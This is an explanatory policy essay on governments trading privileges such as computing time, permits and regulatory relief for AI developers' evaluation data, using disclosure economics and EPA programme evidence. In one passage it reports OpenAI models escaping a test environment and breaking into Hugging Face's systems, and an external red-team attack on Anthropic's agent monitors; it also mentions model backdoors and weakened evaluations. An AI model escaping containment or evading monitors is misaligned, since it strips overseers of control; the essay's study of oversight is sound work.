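# Government privileges in exchange for AI evaluation data

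## What governments want to know and what they can offer

A government can give an AI developer a privilege, such as computing time, a contract or a faster building permit, on condition that the developer supplies evidence about how its AI systems perform and fail. A privilege is anything of value that the government controls and doesn't have to grant. Developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most advanced models. The evidence they supply, called evaluation data, covers a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards. It may be test results, logs or incident records, or access to the model so that somebody else can run the tests.

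Governments want evaluation data to inform their decisions. An official may need to know whether a new model could help an amateur produce a pathogen, how easily a user can get around its refusals, or whether it has evaded controls inside the company that built it. The developer knows the answers, to the extent that anyone does.

### Why the developer knows more

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that developers disclose little about their training data, the safety problems that arose during training, or how their models performed on internal tests. Developers also have internal systems more capable than any available to the public. A government cannot easily build an equivalent model to study instead, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

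Access to the model is only part of the imbalance. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and the people who request evidence from them, including expertise, computing power and infrastructure (the in-house tools for running and analysing models). Without these, a ministry that received a model might be unable to do much with it.

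*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) had already argued that outsiders could rarely check whether a developer's conduct matched its stated principles. It proposed third-party audits and sharing incidents as remedies.

Even developers cannot always predict what a model will do, and tests before release often fail to predict how it will behave afterwards. A government could therefore grant privileges for data that a developer reports honestly but that turns out to be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof leaves society exposed. Learning what developers already know would shorten the wait but not end it.

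### Why published reports do not close the gap

Most large developers publish a model report (or "system card") with each major release. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks three from spring 2025 against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, were among the most detailed then available, but all three failed to meet the same seven of STREAM's 23 criteria. For example, none gave full details of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, and none specified what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

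Omissions like these can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave a score of 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the same score as the earlier o1, so readers would have missed an improvement that showed up on a harder version of the test. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which makes the test, recommends a version in which the model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI wasn't concealing anything, since it named the format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only later.

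Disclosure is not clearly growing either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average score in an annual ranking of developers' openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from new questions and newly ranked companies, so it is weak evidence that any given developer became more secretive.

More publication would help only up to a point, because developers have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) accepts. For example, a full account of how a model might assist a biological attack could itself assist one. Governments can see such details only if they receive them privately.

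### A ladder of evaluation data

Both what a government can learn and the risk to the developer depend on what the developer shares. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the depth of access to the model, the information that comes with it and the time allowed for testing. The details below draw heavily on this taxonomy and are ordered roughly from least to most sensitive.

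Summary scores are at the bottom. They let a government follow the trend from one model to the next, and compare developers if the tests match, but they don't let it check anything. A developer's bare assurance is also at this level. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

Full results and methods come next, including sample sizes, prompts and transcripts. A government can use these to tell whether a low score means the model could not do the task or the tester did not try very hard. Transcripts may contain hazardous details, such as information about particular pathogens, or expose a weakness in the safeguards.

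Incident and near-miss records show what happened in actual use, and tests are a poor substitute for them. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Incident and near-miss records could also embarrass the developer or help someone sue it.

Access to the released model ranks this high, even though any customer can have it, because from this level up the government produces its own evidence instead of reading the developer's. The results may still mislead, since safety filters hide what the model could do without them and query limits can leave too few results for firm conclusions.

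Handing over an unreleased model, or one with reduced safeguards, is a much bigger step. Testers often ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Testing it shows roughly what an attacker could obtain by defeating the safeguards, and if testers get it before release, their findings can still change the decision to release the model. Brundage and colleagues report that CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISSI since autumn 2026), and its British counterpart, UK AISI, have used this kind of pre-deployment testing to find problems that developers then fixed. However, a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

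Time matters at least as much as access at this level. UK AISI and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities.

The highest level of access is to internals and staff. Internals include a model's activations (the numbers passing through the network as it works) and the ability to retrain it, which can bring out behaviour that questioning misses. They also include the company's own systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that outsiders should learn about the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of models used inside a company.

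Outsiders have tried this kind of access only recently. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments.

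Nothing in that account suggests that either company received a government privilege in return, and they gave the access to nonprofits, not to a state. A government considering offering a privilege for top-rung data should first ask whether companies would share the data without one.

The rungs also do not substitute for one another. For example, a hidden backdoor (a secret trigger that changes a model's behaviour) is very hard to find by questioning the model alone, even for a tester who has all the training data. A developer could hand over thousands of pages without settling whether the model has a backdoor.

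### What a government can offer

There is little evidence on which privileges developers want. The most useful list is in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study of how companies use their own models internally that treats privileges as a side issue. The list is based partly on what OpenAI and Anthropic had asked of the US government. Such requests show what companies would like, but not what they would give up to get it.

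Computing power is the obvious thing for governments to offer. The EU already provides access to supercomputers through its AI Factories, and Japan subsidised computing projects in 2024, as *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes. Start-ups and universities probably value this most. Developers that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run have less use for a share of a public supercomputer, but they hold the data that governments most want.

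Permits, land and energy look more promising for the largest developers. Anthropic has asked for 50 gigawatts of additional US power for AI by 2027, and a company in a hurry to build data centres has good reason to value faster permits. Contracts should appeal to developers that sell to the state or hope to, but much less to one that relies on consumer subscriptions.

Lighter rules can mean an exemption or a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the regulator relaxes some rules and observes the results. OpenAI, for example, wanted to preserve its models' ability to learn from copyrighted material. Relief from a rule is worth only as much as the burden it removes, so a government that has imposed few duties on AI has little relief to offer.

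Governments can also offer test sites and classified threat information, which developers cannot easily buy elsewhere. A developer can hardly find out alone whether its model gives away weapons secrets. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest running such tests on government hardware in secure facilities. Developers worried about foreign espionage may also want warnings, security clearances and help during an attack. Governments may need evaluation data to provide this protection. Stix and colleagues point out that a government may have to tailor protection to what an internal system can do, and so would need to see the system first.

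### The test for an exchange

Many arrangements involve a government, a benefit and some data without being exchanges. An arrangement is usually an exchange only if the government would withhold the privilege if the data were not provided.

Suppose a ministry offers a developer six months on a national supercomputer in exchange for the full results of its biological tests. The six months start when the developer delivers the results, and the ministry cuts off access if a promised update does not arrive.

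Suppose a law requires every large developer to report serious incidents within 15 days or pay a fine. This is a mandate rather than an exchange, because the developer gets nothing for complying that the government could withhold. An unconditional subsidy isn't an exchange either. If a region gives a developer cheap land, and the developer later shares some test scores as a courtesy, it would have kept the land without sharing them.

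A safe harbour is harder to classify as an exchange. Suppose a regulator promises never to fine a company based on a near-miss report that the company filed in good faith. The promise removes a risk of sharing but adds no separate reward. Only companies that file get the protection, as in an exchange, but a company that files nothing loses nothing, because it has no report that could be used against it. If the regulator also forgave unrelated violations, that would be a reward, and the arrangement would become an exchange.

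The last category is goodwill pledges. For example, a developer might informally tell a minister that it will share worrying results "where appropriate". Real pledges can be nearly as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy saying that it will "aim to share" relevant information with government if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. The developer decides what to share, and no privilege depends on the pledge.

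Whether a government is offering a privilege depends on how it treated developers before the exchange. If data centres normally wait a year for a grid connection and developers that share data wait four months, the government is offering something. If it starts refusing ordinary connections to developers that keep their results to themselves, those that share are still treated better, but the policy is effectively a mandate. An exchange should leave a developer that declines no worse off than before.

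### Buy it, compel it, or leave it to auditors

Stix and colleagues come closest to arguing for such an exchange. They envisage public-private partnerships in which developers open their internal systems to government scrutiny and get privileged access to resources in return. A willing developer may reveal more than a statute can specify, but it may also hold back while appearing to cooperate. Barnett and Scher list ways this could happen, such as making little effort to draw out dangerous abilities, giving outside testers a weaker version of the model, or leaving key results unreported. They ask how a government could counter this but do not answer.

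Other proposals would simply require the data. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should have to give government safety agencies their models, including versions without safeguards. It cites Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the authorities evaluate general-purpose models and access source code where necessary. A mandate binds developers that would never volunteer, but it does not give governments the expertise to use what they receive.

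Some people prefer private auditors because of that gap. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists or move fast enough, and they would rather not concentrate oversight in one institution. Under their plan, independent auditors would examine confidential material and publish conclusions, while governments would set standards and punish negligent audits. They acknowledge that the plan has a weakness, since auditors who depend on a few large clients for income have missed frauds as big as Enron's.

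These positions are easier to combine than their advocates' arguments suggest. An Illinois law, SB 315, combines compulsion with private auditing by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits in their purchasing contracts, which is close to an exchange, and is one if the government sees the findings. The advocates disagree mainly about whether developers will give enough without compulsion and who is competent to judge what they give.

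Most of the evidence on that comes from outside AI. Economists have modelled what makes firms disclose information, and researchers have evaluated older programmes in which regulators eased rules for companies that supplied data. There are also long records of companies reporting failures in automated driving and aviation under various terms. The evidence from AI itself consists of interviews with people in the industry, a few testing agreements, some government offers, and technical work on keeping shared data secret and checking that it is true. No government appears to have offered some developers a privilege for their evaluation data, offered comparable developers nothing, and then compared what it learned from each group.

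## What economic theory predicts about paying for disclosure

A well-known result in economics implies that a government shouldn't have to give anything in return for evaluation data. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Under certain conditions, buyers treat a seller's silence as a sign that it has bad news, so every seller except the worst does better by disclosing what it knows.

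Suppose developers' safety scores range evenly from 0 to 100 and customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. If nobody publishes, customers assume a score of 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Customers then know that the silent developers are all below 50 and assume a score of 25, so developers between 25 and 50 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with the lowest possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

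*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a "persuasion game" between an interested party and a decision-maker. The main example is a salesman and a buyer, but the paper also mentions a regulated firm and its regulator. The salesman can withhold data about the product but can't misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

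### Why silence persists

These conditions fit AI poorly. First, disclosure has drawbacks for the company. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists several reasons a company might not publish safety research, including that competitors or foreign governments could use it and that writing it up takes work.

Even a modest cost of publishing stops the unravelling early. If that cost is equivalent to 10 points of score in the example above, developers scoring below 20 stay silent. Customers assume that a silent developer scores 10 on average, so publishing would raise their estimate of any of these developers by less than 10 points, which is not enough to cover the cost. These developers are the lowest-scoring fifth, the group a safety agency most wants to hear from.

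In Milgrom's model, the salesman also has to tell the truth, and the buyer notices when he leaves something out. A government reading test results can't count on either. OpenAI's virology score for o3 was accurate, but the format of the test hid an improvement. Officials also rarely know which tests a developer ran, so if a report leaves out a test, they can't tell whether the developer ran it and disliked the result or never ran it.

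Customers may not penalize a company for withholding information, either. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that customers can't adjust what they pay for an AI system if they can't assess how risky it is. The paper compares AI with aviation software, whose safety consumers can't evaluate directly.

People often fail to draw the right conclusion from silence even in a much simpler setting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants decided whether to reveal private information to others. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so they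 had good reason to withhold unfavourable information.

Someone else could supply the scepticism. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers interpret a company's silence. In the 2025 model presented in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, journalists monitor developers' safety practices and tell users, who then decide whether to adopt the product.

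Officials deal repeatedly with the same few developers, so they may learn to distrust silence faster than customers do. But their distrust changes a developer's behaviour only if the developer loses something by staying silent. A government that offers a privilege can impose that loss by withholding it.

### When a developer would accept an exchange

For a developer to gain from joining, the privilege has to be worth more than the expected cost of disclosure. Let B be the privilege's value to the developer, and c the cost of supplying the data, including staff time, redaction and the risk of leaking secrets. Let p be the chance that the data reveal a serious problem, and L the developer's loss if they do, for example from lawsuits or a delayed release. On average, joining is worth B − c − pL.

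Refusing may have a cost too, such as making legislators more likely to impose a mandate. If that cost is M, refusing is worth −M. The developer joins if B − c − pL is at least −M, which rearranges to:

**B + M ≥ c + pL**

Suppose that supplying the data costs $5 million, that a serious finding would cost the developer $500 million, and that refusing costs nothing. Suppose also that a careful developer has a 5% chance of a serious finding and a careless one has a 40% chance. To make supplying the data worthwhile, the careful developer needs a privilege worth at least $5 million + 0.05 × $500 million = $30 million, while the careless developer needs one worth at least $5 million + 0.40 × $500 million = $205 million.

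A $50 million privilege therefore attracts only the careful developer, so the government pays for data from the developer that worries it least. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of selection effect in older regulatory programmes. Raising the offer to $205 million would attract both developers, but if the government had to offer everyone the same terms, the careful developer would get $175 million more than it needed.

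The cost of refusing can replace part of the privilege. If refusing cost the careless developer $155 million, the $50 million privilege would be enough. However, this cost, M, is probably much smaller, because one developer's refusal may barely change the chance of a new law, and a mandate would burden its competitors as well. Some mandates would also make poor threats. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets minimum safety levels for the creator of a general-purpose AI system, for the specialist company that adapts it, or for both. In this model, weak standards for the wrong company can make the final product less safe.

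The careless developer could also qualify by supplying less revealing data. It would accept $50 million if the chance of a serious finding were 9% or lower, which it could achieve by handing over tests that would catch fewer than a quarter of its serious problems. The government would then see both developers join and might conclude that the exchange had worked. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists a similar choice, between disclosing and "window-dressing", as a question its simulation could study, but does not work through the case.

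Reducing the loss from a serious finding is often cheaper than increasing the privilege. A regulator could promise not to fine a developer over data it had volunteered, or a legislature could keep the data out of court. If L falls from $500 million to $100 million, the careful developer needs a privilege worth only $10 million and the careless one needs $45 million, so a $50 million privilege attracts both.

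Lower losses could also change what developers write down. If a company's lawyers advise it not to write a report, an exchange can't obtain one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that fear of liability leads companies to suppress the findings of their own investigations, since these could be used as evidence of negligence. It points to cyber insurance, where there is evidence that this happens.

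### What lower penalties do to deterrence

Reducing the loss L would get the government more data, but it would also give developers less reason to make their systems safe. Suppose that every serious problem comes to light. With L at $500 million, a careless developer that becomes careful cuts its expected losses from $200 million to $25 million, so it would spend up to $175 million on the improvement. With L at $100 million, it would spend at most $35 million.

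But many problems never come to light, which changes the comparison. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a government can sometimes reduce penalties for people who report themselves without weakening deterrence. In the paper's model, people decide whether to do something harmful. An authority examines some of them at random and fines those it catches. Anyone who confesses pays a smaller, certain fine and avoids examination.

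In one economic model of self-reporting, the fine for confessing should equal the full fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A person who has done harm then expects to pay the same either way and may as well confess. The expected fine for the harmful act is unchanged, so the same people commit it. The authority saves money because it no longer has to examine those who confess, and people who dislike risk also benefit from paying a known amount instead of risking the full fine.

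In the example, this rule can justify the whole reduction in L. Suppose that a concealed serious problem has a one in five chance of being discovered, and that discovery would cost the developer $500 million. Concealment then costs $100 million on average, so reporting should cost $100 million too. Whether or not they join, the careless developer expects to lose $40 million and the careful one $5 million. Since staying out no longer reduces these losses, both will join for any privilege that covers the $5 million cost of supplying the data. The earlier thresholds of $10 million and $45 million assumed that nobody would discover what a developer outside the exchange had concealed.

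The result depends heavily on the chance of discovery. If half of all concealed problems came to light, concealing one would cost $250 million on average, so a $100 million penalty for reporting would make carelessness much less expensive. If only one in fifty came to light, concealing one would cost $10 million on average, and developers would keep quiet. A government that cannot discover any concealed problems has to reduce the penalty for reporting to zero to get reports, which leaves no deterrence. When regulators give full immunity, as aviation regulators do for some pilot reports, there must be another reason to be careful, such as the pilot's wish to survive.

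Some governments want an exchange because they have little ability to investigate, but without that ability they can't offer a discount that is both attractive and safe. Building up a testing agency would therefore make voluntary reporting work better, even if the agency rarely had to examine anyone.

Kaplow and Shavell identify other limits. If the authority watches everyone anyway, like police posted along a road, confessions may not reduce its enforcement costs. A government with testers permanently inside every developer would be in a similar position. People may also stay silent because they underestimate the chance of getting caught, because they know their own chance is unusually low, or because they don't know they have done anything wrong. The last two reasons apply well to AI, since outsiders are less likely to notice a fault in a model that a company uses only internally, and a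 company can miss a dangerous ability in its own model. Occasional mistakes by examiners are less of an obstacle, because although they make any enforcement scheme worse, in the economic model they increase the advantage of including self-reporting.

A government also controls only part of L. It can waive its own fines, but it can't stop customers from leaving or competitors from learning something useful. If most of the $500 million comes from lost customers, a safe harbour from fines will hardly change the developer's calculation, and confidentiality would change it more.

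A government can also protect the report while leaving the developer liable for harm. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models a company that sells AI and controls much of the evidence about it. In the model, liability tied directly to harm increases the company's efforts to prevent it, and this effect doesn't depend on how easy the company makes its system to audit. A developer could therefore lose nothing by filing a near-miss report but still pay if the fault later injured somebody. Mandatory incident reporting also increases prevention in the model, in proportion to the chance that an incident reaches the regulator in usable form, so a reporting duty with a narrow scope or weak follow-up adds little.

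### Why timing matters

The participation condition assumes a one-time exchange, but evaluation data go out of date with each new model, so a government usually wants reports over several years. Once a developer has the whole privilege, B no longer affects its decision to supply more data, and only the costs of supplying it remain.

Suppose the careful developer in the original example, with L at $500 million, promises five reports in return for its $50 million privilege. Each report costs it $1 million to prepare and $5 million in expected losses. If the government grants the entire privilege at the start, the developer faces $30 million of costs and no further reward. It might still deliver the reports to protect its reputation or avoid a lawsuit for breach of contract, but the government has lost its leverage. If the government instead releases $10 million of the privilege on receiving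 each report, the developer gains $4 million from each one and has a reason to continue.

Some privileges are much easier to divide than others. A government can release computing time by the month and renew a contract each year, but it can't easily take back land once a data centre stands on it, or a building permit once the building is finished. For land and permits, it could attach the reporting duty to something that continues, such as the electricity supply or the next phase of construction.

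Instalments work best for routine reports and much less well for the most important ones, which disclose serious problems. Suppose the developer discovers a serious problem just before the third report is due. The chance of a serious finding is now 100%, so delivering the report would cost the developer $501 million, while withholding it would forfeit three instalments worth $30 million. The developer would still be better off withholding the report if the government took back the entire $50 million privilege.

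Lower penalties can close that gap. With the penalty that Kaplow and Shavell's rule implies, the developer loses $100 million by reporting and expects to lose the same amount by concealing, so a $10 million instalment makes reporting the better financial choice. Neither instalments nor lower penalties would achieve this alone.

The power to withdraw a privilege gives the government leverage, but it also makes the privilege worth less to the developer. A company will hesitate to build a data centre if an official could cut off its electricity because of a disputed report. The government might also demand more data once the developer depends on the privilege. Written terms defining a breach, and an independent party to settle disputes, would limit the threat of withdrawal and make the privilege more valuable.

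### Rewarding the search for problems

The government also has to decide what to reward. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how paying for each problem that comes to light can fail, even though the government would pay only for results. The paper models payments to private regulators rather than to developers, but its logic is useful for both.

In the model, a government requires AI companies to submit to private regulators. Each regulator first decides whether to be thorough, which costs 1 unit more than being lax. In the main example, a thorough regulator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company and a lax one has no chance. Companies see this choice before deciding whether to be safe. They compete for a large prize, and skipping safety work makes them faster but risks a disaster that would wipe out their gains. A company caught being unsafe must slow to half the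 speed of a safe one. Companies can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when they face a thorough regulator.

Bova and colleagues compare two kinds of payment, each worth 1.2 units. A "bounty" goes to a regulator that catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. Under the paper's formulas, regulators receive the following payoffs.

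| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant, thorough regulator | Vigilant, lax regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row, where companies adapt to the regulator, matters most. There, a thorough regulator deters all unsafe behaviour, so it has nothing to catch and loses 1 unit under a bounty. A bounty above about 1.67 units would make it profitable to pursue companies that are always unsafe, but it would not change the bottom row. Under the vigilant payment, the thorough regulator in that row earns 0.2 and the lax one earns nothing.

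In the model, 50 regulators and 50 companies then imitate whichever of their peers are doing best. With bounties, regulators become lax and companies stay unsafe when society would prefer them to be safe. Vigilant payments make thorough regulators and safe companies much more common. Some regulators still become complacent because, as the top row shows, a lax regulator collects the full payment for no work if companies are always safe. Paying more would keep more regulators thorough, but those regulators would also slow down companies when the risks are low and society gains from faster development.

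A government that rewarded developers for each problem they reported would face much the same difficulty. A developer that had prevented problems would receive nothing, and others might exaggerate minor faults. A better design would grant the privilege for complete data, whatever the results, and revoke it if the developer was found to have concealed something. As with the vigilant payments, this works only if the government can find for itself what others have missed.

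### When rivals learn from a warning

These models leave out competitors, an audience that developers care about a great deal. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic warned the people who had to fix the software, but it also showed competitors how capable the model was. Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

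In Ding's model, a laboratory finds verifiable evidence of a danger and can issue a public warning or stay silent. A warning helps defenders reduce the risk of an accident. A rival that sees the warning then decides whether to speed up its own research, which would increase the risk. The warning contains no technical details, but it suggests that the laboratory has made progress, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. The most advanced laboratories lose the most if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

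That adds a second selection effect to the one in the participation condition. A privilege may fail to attract both careless developers, because they expect bad results, and leading developers, because they have more to lose from being copied.

Subsidies for warnings persuade more laboratories to issue them, including advanced ones, which makes each warning a stronger sign of progress. But rivals then speed up more often, until this deters enough advanced laboratories from warning to restore equilibrium. The table is based on Ding's formulas and numerical example. Amounts are in arbitrary units, and percentages of laboratories count only those that have found a danger.

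| Subsidy | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Chance that a warning makes the rival speed up | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11.3% | 17.5% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18.2% | 28.3% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 100% | +0.077 |

Without a subsidy, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk in this model, because a laboratory that bears part of the harm from an accident issues a warning only if it prevents more harm than the rival's response causes. A subsidy gives the laboratory another reason to warn. Here a small subsidy nearly doubles the reduction in risk, while a large one makes the risk higher than if nobody could issue warnings. The largest subsidy also produces the most warnings, so an official who judged the subsidy by counting them would wrongly conclude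 that the largest was best.

Ding also models a confidential channel at the subsidy of 3.25. A confidential report earns the same reward as a public warning but helps defenders less, because fewer of them hear about the danger. With this channel, the chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up falls from 61% to 8%, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, to 0.159 percentage points. Advanced laboratories can now report without alerting the rival, and about a third of those that report do so confidentially.

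Giving data privately to a government is more like using this confidential channel than issuing a public warning. In the model, however, the channel never leaks, whereas the privilege itself could reveal what a developer found. If a developer received extra computing time and everyone knew that the government gave it only for dangerous findings, competitors would infer that the developer had found something dangerous. This is another reason to grant privileges for complete data regardless of the results.

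*(Pro-) Social Learning and Strategic Disclosure* (Bénabou and Vellodi, 2024) models people who choose between a safe and a risky action and can add their experiences to a public record. In this model, subsidising the cost of disclosure can lead to less disclosure and more experimentation. The model isn't about AI companies, but it suggests that lowering the disclosure cost c may not always produce more data.

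### What models cannot show

These results all depend on quantities that nobody has measured for AI developers. If the careless developer's chance of a serious finding were 8% instead of 40%, it would need a privilege of only $45 million, and the $50 million offer would attract both developers even without protection from losses. A government can use the models to predict whether a change in penalties or rewards would encourage or discourage disclosure, but not to decide whether to offer $50 million or $500 million.

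Ding's model also simplifies what a developer knows by assuming that a laboratory either has evidence of danger or does not. Real test results are often ambiguous, and a developer can avoid bad results by not running the test. An exchange that covers only existing results could make skipping tests more attractive. Ding notes that a change in reporting rules may alter which evaluations companies run, which would make it hard to tell whether companies had changed what they report or what they test.

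Real companies may not behave like the ones in the models. Bova and colleagues assume that companies learn by imitating successful peers, but they accept that this may fit large developers less well, since large developers are likely to plan further ahead. Askell and colleagues treat companies as caring only about profit, which they describe as a worst case. Many employees care about how their systems affect other people, and some data will reach governments for that reason alone. Askell and colleagues also worry that treating companies as purely profit-driven could make them more so. By the same reasoning, rewarding a developer for data it would have shared anyway might teach it to expect a reward.

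Records of who joins an exchange can't settle these questions, because they don't cover the data that other developers withhold. Ding suggests comparing voluntary warnings with confidential logs of every evaluation, which developers would have to file with an oversight body. A government that wanted to know whether its exchange attracted only careful developers would therefore need some mandatory reporting as well.

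## Evaluations of programmes that traded lighter regulation for company data

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run two large programmes in which companies reported on themselves and got lighter treatment. Researchers have studied both using the reports that factories must file on their toxic releases if they use large quantities of toxic chemicals. Factories must file these reports whether or not they join a voluntary programme, so researchers can compare companies that volunteered with companies that did not. Nobody can yet do this for AI developers. The evidence on similar programmes for workplace safety, medical software and finance is thinner.

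### Performance Track

EPA's Performance Track programme ran from 2000 to 2009 and admitted factories, post offices, research centres and other sites. Each member chose its own environmental targets, reported its progress every year, kept a clean legal record and had a formal environmental management system. In return, EPA made members a low priority for routine inspections, let them store hazardous waste for two or three times as long as usual, and accepted less frequent and less detailed reports on some air pollution. It also publicised members and let them fly a Performance Track flag. These privileges depended on the data, since a missing annual report was the most common reason EPA asked a member to leave.

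The privilege was small, however. In 2004, the EPA estimated that the lighter rules would save members a total of about $700,000 over three years, or roughly $1,350 a year per site. In a 2006 survey, members ranked these rules last among twelve possible reasons for joining.

EPA called the members of its Performance Track programme the nation's top environmental performers. Coglianese and Nash tested that claim in several ways in *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014) and found no evidence for it, even though EPA had partly funded their research.

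EPA accepted 783 of 1,044 applications, and the sites it accepted released smaller amounts of toxic chemicals than the sites that were rejected or withdrew. In two of three statistical models, the difference was about three million pounds a year per site. This suggests that EPA picked the cleaner applicants, but it didn't collect the data needed to compare them with the vast majority of sites, which never applied.

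EPA's inspector general made a rough comparison in 2007, using a random sample of members. Of 27 members with suitable data, 22 released fewer toxic chemicals than the average for their industry, and 22 of 35 had better compliance records than average. EPA took this as proof that members led their peers. But most factories can beat an average if a few pollute far more than the rest. If nine factories each release 1 tonne and a tenth releases 91, the average is 10 tonnes and nine of the ten beat it. The inspector general also found that only two of 30 members had met all their own targets. EPA replied that the targets were deliberately ambitious and that members had met more than half of them.

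Another comparison made members look worse. Consultants working with Coglianese and Nash ranked 129 members against all sites that reported toxic releases, using a score that reflects how poisonous the chemicals are and how many people they may reach. If members had been typical, about half would have been in the riskier half of the ranking, but 83 of them (64%) were. This comparison has the opposite flaw to the inspector general's because it ignores a site's size and industry, so a large, well-run chemical plant can rank as riskier than a small, careless workshop.

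The most closely matched comparison was also the smallest. Coglianese and Nash, with a colleague, randomly chose five members in one region and paired each with a site that had never applied but was similar in industry, number of employees, legal record and surrounding community. All ten sites had clean recent records, and nine had reduced their toxic releases. Interviews with their environmental managers revealed no significant difference between members and non-members in how responsibly they behaved. Members differed mainly in wanting recognition and enjoying contact with regulators and community groups, while managers at the other sites preferred to concentrate on their work. Five pairs are too few to rule out a modest difference in performance, but if the programme had identified the national leaders, the difference should have been visible.

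EPA kept trying to increase membership by offering bigger rewards. Coglianese and Nash argue that this was self-defeating, because officials make bigger rewards harder to get. Officials expect criticism if a reward goes to a polluter, so they demand more paperwork and proof. In the participation condition, the cost of supplying the data, c, rises with the value of the privilege, B.

Among three EPA programmes, those that asked more of companies had fewer participants. Nearly 1,300 companies joined the 33/50 Program, which asked for little more than a letter promising to reduce certain chemicals and sent a certificate in return. Performance Track had a 29-page application form and 547 members when it closed. Project XL offered to waive almost any environmental rule if a company could show that its environmental performance would be better without the rule, but it attracted only about 50 participants.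 Intel's agreement under Project XL took 100 meetings of four to six hours each.

Coglianese and Nash found a similar pattern across 29 EPA partnership programmes, but they graded rewards and entry requirements on a crude three-point scale and could not adjust for how many companies were eligible for each programme. A small membership would matter less for AI, where a few developers hold most of the data. But the political pressure would probably be greater, because cheap power for a leading AI company would attract more criticism than giving a factory longer to remove its waste.

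### The Audit Policy

Performance Track members mostly reported good results, on targets they had chosen. EPA's Audit Policy, which began in 1995, instead asks companies to report their own violations. A company that finds a violation through its own checks must disclose it in writing within 21 days, and before EPA would probably have found it anyway. The company must usually correct the violation within 60 days, and it must take steps to prevent a repeat. In return, EPA reduces or waives the penalty and gives a loose assurance that it will not recommend criminal prosecution. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify.

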